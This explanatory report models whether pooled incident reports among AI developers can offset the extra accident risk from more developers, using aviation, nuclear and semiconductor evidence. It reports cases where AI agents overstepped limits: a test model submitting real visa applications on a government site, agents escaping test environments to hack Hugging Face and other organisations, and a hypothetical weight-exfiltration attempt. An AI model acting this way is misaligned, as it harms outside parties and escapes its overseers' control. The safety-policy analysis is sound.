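# Incident sharing among AI developers: can pooled lessons offset the risk of having more of them?

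## Why more AI developers can mean more accidents, and what sharing could change

Incident sharing means that organisations running a hazardous technology tell one another about their failures, so that others can correct the same fault before it hurts anyone. Airlines and nuclear power operators have done this for decades. In 2026 governments and AI companies began to discuss doing the same for advanced AI, after several cases in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human supervision) got out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. The developers discussed here are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

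Each AI developer runs some risk of a serious accident. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in September 2026 that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology", according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). If that is true of one developer, it is presumably true of every developer that joins the field, so fifteen developers have more chances to cause an accident than five. Altman said AI companies should learn from each accident, as aviation does. That is a reasonable answer, but he did not give the figures needed to judge whether it would offset the extra risk from having more developers.

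### How risk adds up across developers

If each AI developer has a 2% chance of a serious accident in any one year, the chance that at least one of them has an accident that year is 9.6% with five developers and 26.1% with fifteen. Each developer avoids an accident with probability 0.98, so all five do with probability 0.98 to the fifth power, about 0.904, and all fifteen with probability 0.98 to the fifteenth, about 0.739. Subtracting each from 1 gives the two results. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the true figure.

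The calculation assumes that an accident at one developer makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. This is probably false, since developers train their models by similar methods and one bad piece of shared software could cause trouble at several of them in the same month. In the extreme case, a single common fault would cause every accident, so that in a bad year all the developers had one and in other years none did. The chance of a bad year would then be 2% with either five or fifteen developers, but a bad year would bring fifteen accidents instead of five. The average number of accidents per year would be the same as under independence, 0.1 for five developers and 0.3 for fifteen. Because this average does not depend on whether accidents at different firms are linked, it is a steadier guide than the chance of at least one accident.

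Assuming that every developer has the same accident rate is another simplification. Newcomers may have less money and experience than established firms. If the ten developers added to the original five each had a 4% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident would be 39.9% and the expected number across the industry would be 0.5. But they might also copy the established firms' precautions and do better.

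Finally, the calculation assumes that each developer's risk stays at 2% however many developers there are. Advocates of sharing dispute this assumption. A new developer adds failures but also experience, and if every firm can learn from every other, the risk at each may fall as the number of firms grows. If the number of developers triples, each one's risk has to fall from 2% to about 0.67% to keep the industry total the same. Whether that is plausible depends on how fast accident rates fall with experience and how long a fix takes to reach other firms.

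In US civil aviation, a falling accident rate has not always meant fewer accidents. *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* (Daleo) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's counts as 1,507 accidents in 2010, about 6.6 per 100,000 flight hours, and 1,201 in 2024, about 4.5 per 100,000. These figures imply that flight hours grew by roughly a sixth while accidents fell by a fifth. Between 2020 and 2024, the rate fell by about a fifth, from 5.6 to 4.5, but accidents rose from 1,141 to 1,201 because pilots flew nearly a third more hours. That growth was unusual, since the pandemic had kept many aircraft on the ground in 2020.

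AI has no agreed unit of activity like aviation's flight hour, so the practical measure is accidents per developer per year. This measure is crude because a developer that runs ten times as many agents as another presumably has more chances to fail.

### Accidents, incidents and near misses

An incident is any unintended failure worth reporting, whether or not it did harm. On a street of restaurants whose deep fryers have thermostats that can stick, a stuck thermostat that ruins a batch of chips is an incident. If the oil catches fire and the flames reach the flat upstairs, that is an accident, meaning an unintended event that does serious harm to people, property or systems outside the operator's control. If the oil starts to smoke and the cook cuts the power in time, the incident is also a near miss, because it could have become an accident but did not. The accident rate is the expected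 number of accidents per restaurant per year. If a thermostat sticks next door a month later, that is a repeat, a failure of a kind that another firm has already suffered. Repeats are the failures that sharing can most directly remove, because the first restaurant to have the problem had nobody to learn from.

AI cases fit these terms, though not always neatly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which a model was asked to fill in a practice copy of a United States government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems, so this was an incident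 and not an accident. Whether it was a near miss depends on how much harm a larger number of such applications could have done, and people could fairly disagree about that.

In a more serious case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI had not intended the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. The break-in caused harm outside the developer's control, so it was an accident if that harm counts as serious. But California officials said it fell short of the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The brief recommends that mandatory reporting also cover near misses.

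Aviation counts accidents and close calls separately. The NTSB figures above leave out close calls, but the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tracks runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway by mistake. There were 33 incursions per million takeoffs and landings in 2023 and 26 per million in the part of 2026 that Daleo covers. Most harmed nobody, and a reporting rule limited to accidents would miss them.

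### What one firm's failure can do for another

The simplest help is a warning about a specific fault. The restaurant owner next door hears that a certain make of thermostat sticks and checks the fryer that evening. Such a warning takes a few lines to write and can help within hours, but only people with the same equipment can use it. Other developers could learn from the visa case to check whether a test model can reach the live version of a website when the practice version fails, but this would be of little use to a developer whose test models have no internet connection.

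Pooling reports can also reveal rare patterns that no single report shows. Suppose that in any one restaurant the thermostat sticks once in 50 years. An owner may never see it happen, and one who does cannot tell whether the cause is bad design or bad luck. Two hundred restaurants that pool their reports will see about four cases a year, and after a few years somebody may notice that most of them followed a change of cleaning fluid. Of the benefits of sharing, this one grows most clearly with the number of firms, so it is the best reason to think that a larger industry could be safer. But it requires firms to report dull failures as well as dramatic ones, in a form that lets an analyst compare them.

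Something similar happened in 2026 without a formal pool. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, Meta and Google said their systems had also hacked other organisations, The Straits Times reports. The four companies had the same type of failure, which suggests a common weakness, perhaps in how developers confine agents during tests, more than four unrelated mistakes. But four cases disclosed under public scrutiny are weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

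The third form of help is a tested fix. Suppose the owner who had the fire decides to add a second cut-off switch and tries two that fail before finding one that works. The neighbours can install the working switch and skip the trials. This helps them more than a warning does, but the owner gives up more by sharing it, because a useful description of the fix may reveal how the kitchen runs, and rivals get for free what the owner paid to find out. The fix may also fail to transfer. A switch made for one fryer might not fit another, and a change that stops one company's model from leaving its test environment might not work on a model that another company trained differently.

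Existing rules do more to promote warnings about incidents than to spread fixes. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face case, but the EU regime does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

### The comparison with aviation

Other industries have organisations that do this work. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for United States aviation, collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about hazards and their own mistakes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, sends experts to inspect its members' plants. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, does similar work worldwide. The nearest counterpart among AI developers is the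 Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded body through which leading companies share safety and security information.

Researchers compared AI with aviation and nuclear power before most politicians did. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argued in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in both industries, and drew eight lessons from the two industries for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF).

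On 28 October 2026, Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, told an online meeting of leaders that after serious AI incidents "the lessons should not be confined to one country or one company". He pointed to international aviation, where people report and study near misses as well as incidents, and proposed a small reporting pilot for AI. His minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, had said in September that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, according to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. A United Nations expert panel also called for stricter AI rules modelled on those for aviation or nuclear power, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Zahlreiche Staats- und Regierungschefs fordern verbindliche Sicherheitsregeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

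Support for sharing incident reports is wider than support for the analogy. A joint statement of 21 September, endorsed by 22 leaders, asked governments to set up systems for sharing reports of serious safety incidents. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it at its launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, though France endorsed it later. Separately, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, as Hoefer notes.

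Wong and Teo drew somewhat different lessons from aviation. Wong emphasized reporting failures and learning from them. Teo stressed the thousands of standards for building and servicing aircraft and running airports, most of which apply before anything has gone wrong. Aviation did both at once, and fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights to one per 5.6 million over a decade, according to figures from the airline association IATA in Cyprus Mail's *Rising satellite interference highlights need for tech backup in air travel* (2026). IATA's safety director, Mark Searle, praised a culture in which people report their own errors, but he also gave weight to technology and standards, and said the next big gain would come from applying existing standards consistently. Aviation supports the case for sharing in AI only if sharing accounts for a good part of this improvement, and the accident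 record alone cannot show how much it contributed.

For sharing to help, failures would also have to carry over from one firm to another. Many airlines fly the same types of aircraft, so a cracked part at one is a direct warning to the rest, but each leading AI developer trains its own models. Lessons may also go out of date faster in AI. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, which argues for aviation as the model for governing AI, points out that one flexible rulebook has carried aviation from propeller planes to jets that land themselves. That took most of a century. Anthropic's visa applications began in May and the company disclosed them in October. At the pace of 2026, a developer could easily have moved on to a new model by then.

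Teo observed that neither passengers nor crew would board without good assurances, which gives airlines a strong commercial reason to learn. The 2026 incidents affected organisations, such as Hugging Face and the State Department, that were not involved in the tests that caused them. Unlike passengers, these organisations could not have protected themselves by staying away, so developers may need some other pressure to act on one another's lessons.

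It would also be hard to tell from accident counts whether sharing was working. American aviation has over a thousand accidents a year, enough for a drop of a fifth to stand out. Fifteen AI developers, each with the illustrative 2% annual risk, would average three accidents a decade. Even if sharing had no effect, about one decade in five would have at most one accident, so a few years without an accident would be weak evidence that it worked. Incidents and near misses are more frequent, so changes in their number could show up sooner, provided that firms report them just as faithfully when the news is bad.

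## Work out how far each developer's accident rate must fall

If the number of developers grows from five to fifteen, each one's yearly chance of an accident must fall by two thirds, from 2% to about 0.67%, to keep the expected number of accidents steady. This also keeps the yearly chance of at least one accident at about 9.6%. For fifteen developers to be as likely as five to avoid any accident, each one's chance of avoiding an accident must rise from 0.98 to the cube root of 0.98, about 0.9933. The arithmetic here and below is original and illustrative, except where it is attributed to a named study.

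The target is stricter if the newcomers are less careful. If the ten newcomers start at 4%, every developer's rate has to fall by four fifths to bring the industry total back to what it was with five developers.

Aviation planners had to make the same calculation in the 1990s. The American fatal accident rate was low, at 0.3 per million departures, but it had been flat for two decades while traffic grew. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) cited a Boeing projection that an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost weekly by 2015 unless the global accident rate fell. The commission called for a five-fold cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that fatal accidents in general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) could rise from an average of 380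 a year to 484 by 2007 if the rate did not improve.

In 2015 airlines had about one major accident a month, not one a week. The Los Angeles Times' *Airline mishaps remained low in 2015* (2016) reports 37.6 million flights that year and one major accident per 3.1 million flights. A later edition of Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* gives a 60% fall in the fatal accident rate over two decades, while departures rose by more than 20%. A fall of only about a sixth would have offset that growth, so the number of fatal accidents roughly halved. If the number of AI developers tripled, each developer's accident rate would have to fall by 67% to keep the total number of accidents from rising, which is more than airlines achieved in those two decades.

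Holding the total number of accidents constant may also be too modest a goal. MIT's *The Future of Nuclear Power* (2003) considered an expansion from the equivalent of 366 large reactors to 1,000 or more by 2050. Cutting the accident rate per reactor by a factor of about 2.7 would have kept the expected number of core accidents the same. The study team called for a tenfold cut, from one serious core accident per 10,000 reactor-years to one per 100,000, because they wanted fewer than one serious release of radioactivity in 50 years. Over that period, 1,000 reactors would be expected to have about 5 core accidents at the old rate and 0.5 at the new one. The team expected advanced reactor designs to deliver most of the cut, so their target did not depend on operators learning from one another.

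The formula behind the 9.6% also assumes that nobody reacts to anything during the year. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced systems, rejects the same formula for a group of AI subsystems, partly because developers see failed attempts and respond. If one AI system made a competent attempt to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company, the developer would probably watch all similar systems more closely. This could happen the same day within one company, but a rival can react only after somebody tells it.

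### Letting the rate fall with experience

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists faster learning from failures and fewer repeated mistakes among the benefits of sharing incidents. They are different effects and need different models. Economists usually describe learning with a curve:

rate = a × E^(−b)

The rate is the number of accidents per unit of work, where one unit is what a developer does in a year at today's scale. E is the developer's effective experience, which is its own experience plus a share s of all other developers' experience. If s is 0, it learns nothing from other firms, and if s is 1, it learns as much from their work as from its own. The constant a sets the starting level, and b is the learning exponent. At b = 0.3, each doubling of effective experience cuts the rate by about 19%.

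Accident rates fall slowly with experience on this curve. At b = 0.3, a firm needs 39 times as much experience to cut its rate to a third, but pooling everything with fourteen equal firms gives it only 15 times as much as it would have alone. Whether that is enough depends on what the extra developers do.

Suppose first that the developers split a fixed amount of work, perhaps because chips or customers are limited. Fifteen firms then do the work that five did, so each has a third of the experience. Without sharing, accidents per unit of work rise by a factor of 3^0.3, or 1.39, and the industry has 39% more accidents because the total work is the same. With full sharing, each firm learns from the whole industry's experience, which has not changed, so the split adds no accidents. Each developer's yearly chance of an accident then falls by two thirds only because it does a third as much work.

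Nuclear power offers some evidence that splitting up an industry makes it perform worse. In *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, Lester and McCabe (1993) found that American plants ran noticeably worse than French ones because the American industry used several reactor types and its many utilities had few sites with more than one reactor. They measured operating performance, not accidents, but the finding on reactor types is a bad sign for AI, where every leading developer trains its own models.

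Now suppose that each newcomer adds a full developer's work to the industry, so total work triples. Without sharing, accidents also triple. If firms share fully both before and after the growth, the pool of experience triples too, which cuts the accident rate by 28%, so accidents rise to 3 × 0.72 = 2.16 times the old total. With full sharing, total accidents are proportional to N^(1−b), where N is the number of developers. They therefore rise with every new developer unless b is at least 1, the value at which each doubling of experience would halve the accident rate.

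Sharing looks best when five firms that keep their lessons to themselves are compared with 15 that share everything. Each firm's effective experience rises from one unit to 15, but the industry still has 1.33 times as many accidents. Accidents would stay level if b were about 0.41, meaning that each doubling of experience cuts the accident rate by about a quarter. An industry can gain from switching to sharing only once. If it later grows from 15 developers to 45, all of them already sharing, accidents rise by the same factor of 2.16 as before.

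Full sharing is an extreme assumption. Research on computer chips offers a more realistic value of s. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) uses quarterly firm-level data on seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. Firms learned three times as much from an extra unit of their own production as from an extra unit of another firm's, which puts s at about a third. The average learning rate was 20% per doubling, equivalent to b of about 0.32. These figures describe chip production, and accidents may behave differently.

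The table shows accidents with fifteen developers as a multiple of accidents with five, at b = 0.3.

| What the ten extra developers do | No sharing | s = 1/3 | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the same total work | 1.39 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Add their own work; firms shared before the growth too | 3.00 | 2.30 | 2.16 |
| Add their own work; firms begin sharing only with the growth | 3.00 | 1.78 | 1.33 |

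Even partial sharing removes most of the added risk of splitting a fixed amount of work among more developers. When newcomers add work, partial sharing makes that risk harder to offset. Reducing s from 1 to 1/3 raises the break-even value of b from 1 to 1.24 if the firms shared all along, and from 0.41 to 0.63 if they begin sharing when the growth starts.

The table treats the fifteen developers as if they all started together, but real newcomers join an industry that already has experience. Suppose five firms have each worked for ten years and share fully when ten more arrive. A year later, the pool holds 65 firm-years of experience instead of 55. This cuts each firm's accident rate by only 5%, so total accidents are 2.85 times what five firms would have had. After ten years, they are still 2.44 times the five-firm total. The newcomers gain a lot from the existing pool, though. Without it,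 a firm with one year's experience would have about twice the accident rate of a firm with eleven.

The curve also assumes that learning is automatic. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve in chip making to deliberate work on improving output and costs, and finds that a firm loses some of what it learned while developing a process when it moves the process elsewhere. An AI developer that files incident reports but never studies them would presumably learn little, and one that replaces its model every few months may lose part of what it learned. The constant a could also rise as models become more capable, in which case developers would have to learn just to keep their accident rate from rising.

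### Repeats, and how fast a fix must travel

Sharing also prevents repeats, and a model of one fault at a time shows this better than the learning curve does. Suppose all developers test their agents in the same kind of sealed environment, and it has a flaw that lets an agent reach the open internet. Each developer runs into the flaw at random, at an average rate of r times a year. The first to do so fixes it, and the others install the fix after a delay D. During the delay, each of the other N − 1 developers has a chance of 1 − e^(−rD) of running into the flaw as well. The expected number of repeats is therefore:

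(N − 1) × (1 − e^(−rD))

If each developer hits the flaw once every two years on average (r = 0.5) and the fix takes four months to spread, each of the others has a 15% chance of a repeat. That makes 0.6 expected repeats with five developers and 2.1 with fifteen. If the fix spreads in two weeks, the expected repeats fall to 0.08 and 0.27. Without sharing, every developer would eventually hit the flaw, so there would be four repeats with five developers and 14 with fifteen.

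Speed therefore matters more as the industry grows, and an arrangement that is quick enough for five developers could be too slow for fifteen. For fifteen developers to have no more repeats than five had with a four-month delay, the fix must reach everyone in under five weeks. When delays are short, the number of repeats is roughly the number of other developers times r times D, so the delay has to shrink by about the same factor as the number of other developers grows.

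Sharing does nothing about the first occurrence, because nobody has a lesson to pass on until then. On average the flaw first shows up after 1/(Nr) years, which is 4.8 months with five developers and 1.6 months with fifteen. Earlier discovery lets the industry fix the flaw sooner, but it gives regulators and the eventual victims less time to prepare. Preventing repeats also helps little if the first occurrence is a catastrophe.

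Suppose a rare fault would occur at any one developer once in 50 years. Over ten years, five developers that do not share should expect 0.91 occurrences between them, and fifteen should expect 2.72. If the fifteen instantly shared a perfect fix, they would expect 0.95. For a fault like this, sharing offsets almost all of the increase from adding developers, a far better result than the learning curve gave. But if the original five also shared instantly, they would expect only 0.63.

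The result is so favourable because in this model every developer has the same fault and newcomers bring none of their own. A fault that comes from one company's training method won't recur at other companies, so sharing it prevents no repeats. If most faults are like that, each new developer adds to the total. The benefit of sharing depends heavily on what proportion of failures developers have in common, which nobody seems to have estimated for AI.

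The model also assumes that the fix always works. It may be too pessimistic in another respect, because an occurrence need not be an accident. If only one occurrence in ten does serious harm and the rest are near misses, fifteen developers that share fixes within four months expect about 0.3 accidents from the r = 0.5 flaw, compared with 0.5 for five developers that each fix it only after their own first occurrence. The 0.3 figure holds only if developers report near misses as promptly as accidents.

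### When developers react to becoming safer

In both models, developers don't react to changes in risk. In practice, a developer that feels safer may move faster and lose part of the safety gain. Some economic models of races between AI companies include this reaction, but they generally cover a single catastrophe rather than repeated accidents.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Finishing sooner improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's value. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the main version, the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories,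 as if they were splitting a fixed risk. Risk still rises with their number, because each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to beat. Two laboratories put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%.

Gan also tries the other assumption, that each laboratory carries a fixed danger, so each new one adds to the total risk. Laboratories may then slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one laboratory to five. Gan describes the risk levels as a scenario, not an estimate, and the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The finding that more laboratories mean more risk under both assumptions deserves more weight than these levels,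 though it also depends on the chosen calibration.

In this model, incident sharing helps mainly by making safety research more productive. If that research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept the same pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Roughly, if racing cancelled 30%, shared lessons would have to cut the accident rate by about 95% before developers reacted to achieve the target of a two-thirds cut.

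That is only a rough guide, because safety knowledge in the model grows with time and research effort, not with accidents or additional laboratories. A year of safety research at the baseline level cuts the danger at each later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. At that rate, the two-thirds cut would take about 13 months, far less time than on the learning curve at b = 0.3. But Gan chose the 36% figure to fit another of the AI Futures Project's judgments. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard.

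*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result about how firms react. In its model, two firms risk disaster whenever their capabilities exceed a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. Faster safety progress makes the firms more likely to hold back instead of racing. The results may differ because these firms can pause when they get ahead of the threshold, while each of Gan's laboratories picks one pace for the whole race. So it is uncertain whether safer methods would lead developers to speed up at all. Neither model lets firms learn from what goes wrong at other firms.

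More competition could also undermine the most favourable result above, that splitting work adds no risk under full sharing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). They found that dividing the same pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and makes the outcome more dangerous. Above a certain number, firms race even though they expect to lose from reaching the goal. If that is right, fifteen small developers could share every lesson and still have more accidents than five large ones, because they would put fewer resources into applying the lessons.

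In the version of an older race model described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner was, so extra developers raise it only if competition makes the winner less careful. This model fits a single disaster at the end of a race better than the incidents of 2026, which several companies caused during testing, well before any company had won the race.

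Shared lessons might also change when companies release their systems. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a firm may delay release to learn from its rivals' experiments at their expense. Better incident reports would presumably make waiting more attractive, which could reduce accidents by slowing releases, or leave fewer firms doing the experiments that everyone learns from. They also found that a race to release too early is more likely when firms' technologies are similar. Similar technologies would also make one developer's failures more useful to another, which raises s, so the industry that learns fastest from shared incidents might also be under the most pressure to release too soon.

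## Find out how much firms learn from other firms' accidents

The calculations above used a learning exponent of 0.3 and, for partial sharing, a spillover share of a third. Both come from memory chip manufacturing, and no study appears to have measured the two together for accidents. Researchers have studied accidents at airlines, railroads and rocket operators, shutdowns at nuclear reactors, and bank failures. Most concluded that firms learn something from failure, and several found that they also learn from other firms. Few of the results can be converted into a value of b or s, and a statistical flaw may have produced some of them.

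### What another firm's experience is worth

Even if a firm learns only a third as much from a rival's experience as from its own, it can learn more from its rivals combined than from its own experience when it has many of them. Among fifteen equal firms, each would get about four fifths of its effective experience from the other fourteen. Irwin and Klenow, whose chip study supplied the one-third figure, also found that learning spilled over as much between firms in different countries as between firms in the same country.

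The chip makers were competitors, so the one-third figure probably reflects what leaks out through suppliers, published work and engineers who change jobs. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, pointed out that firms can gain by pooling the knowledge that does not leak. Fourteen leading American chip makers formed a consortium to work together in 1987. An organised exchange might therefore push s above a third, though nobody knows how far. *Learning by Doing and Plant Characteristics*, a study of US plants, found stronger spillovers between firms than within them. "Within" presumably means between plants of the same company, so the finding suggests that company boundaries block less knowledge than one might expect, not that a rival's experience is worth more than a plant's own.

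Accidents are much rarer than batches of chips, which makes learning from them harder to measure. The most detailed accident study, *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002), covers 310 US airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. It examines what predicted each airline's yearly number per 100,000 departures, controlling for the airline's size, age, profits and recent record. It measures outside experience by the total distance that all airlines had flown.

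Outside experience made no detectable difference across the whole sample. But airlines that flew many types of aircraft had lower rates as the industry's miles accumulated, while those that flew few types did not. Airlines with mixed fleets tend to be large, and they may have departments that study industry data, or regulators may press them harder.

This result gives no usable value of b. Each doubling of industry miles was associated with about 2.0 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures at the mixed-fleet airlines, whose average was 2.8. That would put b at about 1.7, far above the value for any ordinary learning curve. In a stricter version of the analysis, the fall per doubling was 5.2, more than the average rate itself. The estimates are probably this large because the count of miles starts in 1983, so it grew about nineteenfold during the study and largely tracked the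 passage of time. Haunschild and Sullivan say that the count also reflects better technology and changes in regulation.

How much a firm learns from other firms' accidents may also depend on its own accident record. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was away from its target, it learned less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. If that is right, s varies with a firm's accident rate relative to its target, and firms close to their target will learn least from others.

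*Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others* (Kim and Miner, 2007) found that failures and near-failures at other banks and at thrifts (savings institutions) helped American commercial banks to survive, and that local cases helped more. This is the closest evidence in the literature for sharing near misses between firms. But survival is a loose measure of learning, since a bank may also last longer because a failed neighbour's customers move to it. Survival also can't be converted into an accident rate, so the study gives no value of b, and s would differ between nearby and distant banks.

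### How fast rates fall with experience

The best evidence on b for a hazardous technology comes from American nuclear reactors. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) used records of 5,349 periods of operation between shutdowns at 47 reactors, from 1976 to 1991, to measure the risk that a running reactor would have to stop unexpectedly. Most of these stops begin with a scram, a sudden emergency shutdown that strains the equipment and can turn a small fault into a larger one. The study adjusted for the time since the last refuelling and the length of the previous outage, both of which affect the risk.

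Compared with 1976–1979, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–1985 and 49% lower in 1986–1991 (95% confidence interval 44% to 54%). The typical reactor in the sample started in 1973, so it had about 4.5 years of operation by the middle of the first period and 15.5 by the middle of the last. If its own experience accounted for the whole drop in risk, b would be about 0.55. But the number of operating American plants grew by 66% in the decade after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the industry's total experience rose faster than any one plant's. Counting some of the industry's experience would lower b.

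Experience probably does not explain all of the improvement. A learning curve fitted to the first and last periods predicts that risk would have fallen by about a third by the early 1980s, but the measured fall was only 20%. David and colleagues noticed that improvement sped up as plants entered their second decade, when other studies found that gains slow sharply. The timing fits the reforms after Three Mile Island better, because these took years to carry out. Training staff increased eightfold between 1979 and 1989, and the number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 to 71 by 1988. David and colleagues think the reforms may have played a major part but say their results cannot show how much.

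Rocket launches offer a more direct test of learning from failure. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, studied orbital launches around the world between 1957 and 2004. They found that organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. This comparison does not measure how much organisations learn from a rival's launches compared with their own. Launch failures are also high profile and hard to conceal (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010), whereas an AI developer can often keep a failure to itself.

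Several of these studies have a more basic problem, which is that the usual method can show learning where there was none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the method on simulated data in which nobody learned anything. Each data set had 1,000 attempts, and each attempt had a 1% chance of failing regardless of earlier results. The method tries to predict each result from the running totals of past successes and failures. The total of successes climbs steadily between failures, and each run of successes ends in a failure, so the estimates wrongly show successes raising the risk and failures lowering it. Across 1,000 such data sets, most results were statistically significant by the normal test.

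The paper lists the airline, railroad and launch studies among those that use similar models, but it did not reanalyse them. The launch study looks the most vulnerable to the problem, because it uses running totals of successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan's result on an airline's own accidents is less vulnerable, because they counted only the previous three years, and the paper recommends a moving window of this kind. But they used a running total for industry miles, so that result deserves less trust.

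The critique used an improved method to test whether a failed liver transplant changed the results of the next few operations. It found no direct evidence of learning, and in some versions of the test a failure made another failure more likely. If a hospital does not visibly learn from its own failures that quickly, a report of a rival's failure is unlikely to help it without further work. But this test would miss a lesson that takes a year to absorb.

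### What else improved at the same time

Safer equipment, stricter regulation and greater public attention tend to arrive at the same time as shared lessons, and all of them lower accident rates. *No Firm Is an Island* points out that after a serious accident, regulators, industry bodies and others draw their own conclusions and press them on every firm. A firm that had no accident may therefore improve because of a new rule, even if nobody there read about the accident. Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours?* separates four ways a railroad can learn from accidents: analysing its own, copying another railroad's response, adopting an outside agency's recommendations after a particular accident, or following rules that the agency bases on patterns across all accidents.

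The outside agency's effect inflates the estimate if the aim is to measure what firms learn from one another unaided. But if the aim is to know whether a system for sharing incidents works, the agency may be part of that system, and its effect should be counted. In either case, the estimate should exclude the effect of new equipment that firms would have bought anyway.

The number of recorded incidents can also change when safety does not. The FAA introduced computerised surveillance in 1984, and airlines' recorded incidents rose substantially as a result. Haunschild and Sullivan therefore checked accidents separately, since these are hard to hide, and still found that airlines with more varied past accidents later had fewer accidents.

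Chance could also make the results misleading. The reactors with the worst early records improved most. Of the fifteen with the highest outage risk before 1980, twelve improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with three of the fifteen with the lowest. Poor performers may have copied good ones, or their early figures may have been unlucky. David and colleagues reject bad luck as the explanation because the best plants did not drift towards the average in the same way. But the gap did not close in relative terms, as the riskiest plant had more than eight times the outage risk of the safest one in both the first period and the last. Some good plants also made large proportional improvements. The risk at Point Beach 1 in Wisconsin fell by about three fifths from an already low level, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

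### What makes a lesson travel

Firms seem to learn more from failures with varied causes than from repeated failures of one kind. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted the causes of airline accidents and incidents into 23 categories and measured how evenly each airline's recent causes were spread across them. The average rate was 4.1 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, and an airline whose spread was one standard deviation wider had about 1.7 fewer.

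An airline executive gave an example of how this might work. A pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft, and within a year a maintenance crew at the same airline forgot to refit covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. After two such different accidents, the airline looked for a common cause and found that pressure to depart on time had contributed to both. If both accidents had involved ice, it might have blamed the pilots without looking for a deeper cause.

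This is an argument for pooling, because reports from fifteen firms will usually have more varied causes than reports from one. But the measured effect came from each airline's own accidents, and it was absent among the largest carriers. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that the big airlines may learn from variety across the industry instead, but they did not test this.

Airlines that had accidents and incidents with a single cause later had fewer of the same type, but they showed no such improvement after events in which two or three causes combined. So sharing a fix among AI developers would probably work better at preventing repeats of a simple flaw, such as a test environment with an open network connection, than of a failure in which the model, the test and the staff all played a part.

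Similar equipment helps, but it isn't enough. In ten of eleven groups of reactors that shared a site and an operator, David and colleagues found no significant difference in outage risk between the reactors. The exception, Millstone in Connecticut, was the only site with reactors from different manufacturers. However, reactors with the same operator usually also have the same management. Brunswick 2 in North Carolina and Cooper Station in Nebraska were both General Electric reactors of about the same size and started within a year of each other, but they had different operators. Before 1980, Brunswick 2 had four times the outage risk of Cooper Station.

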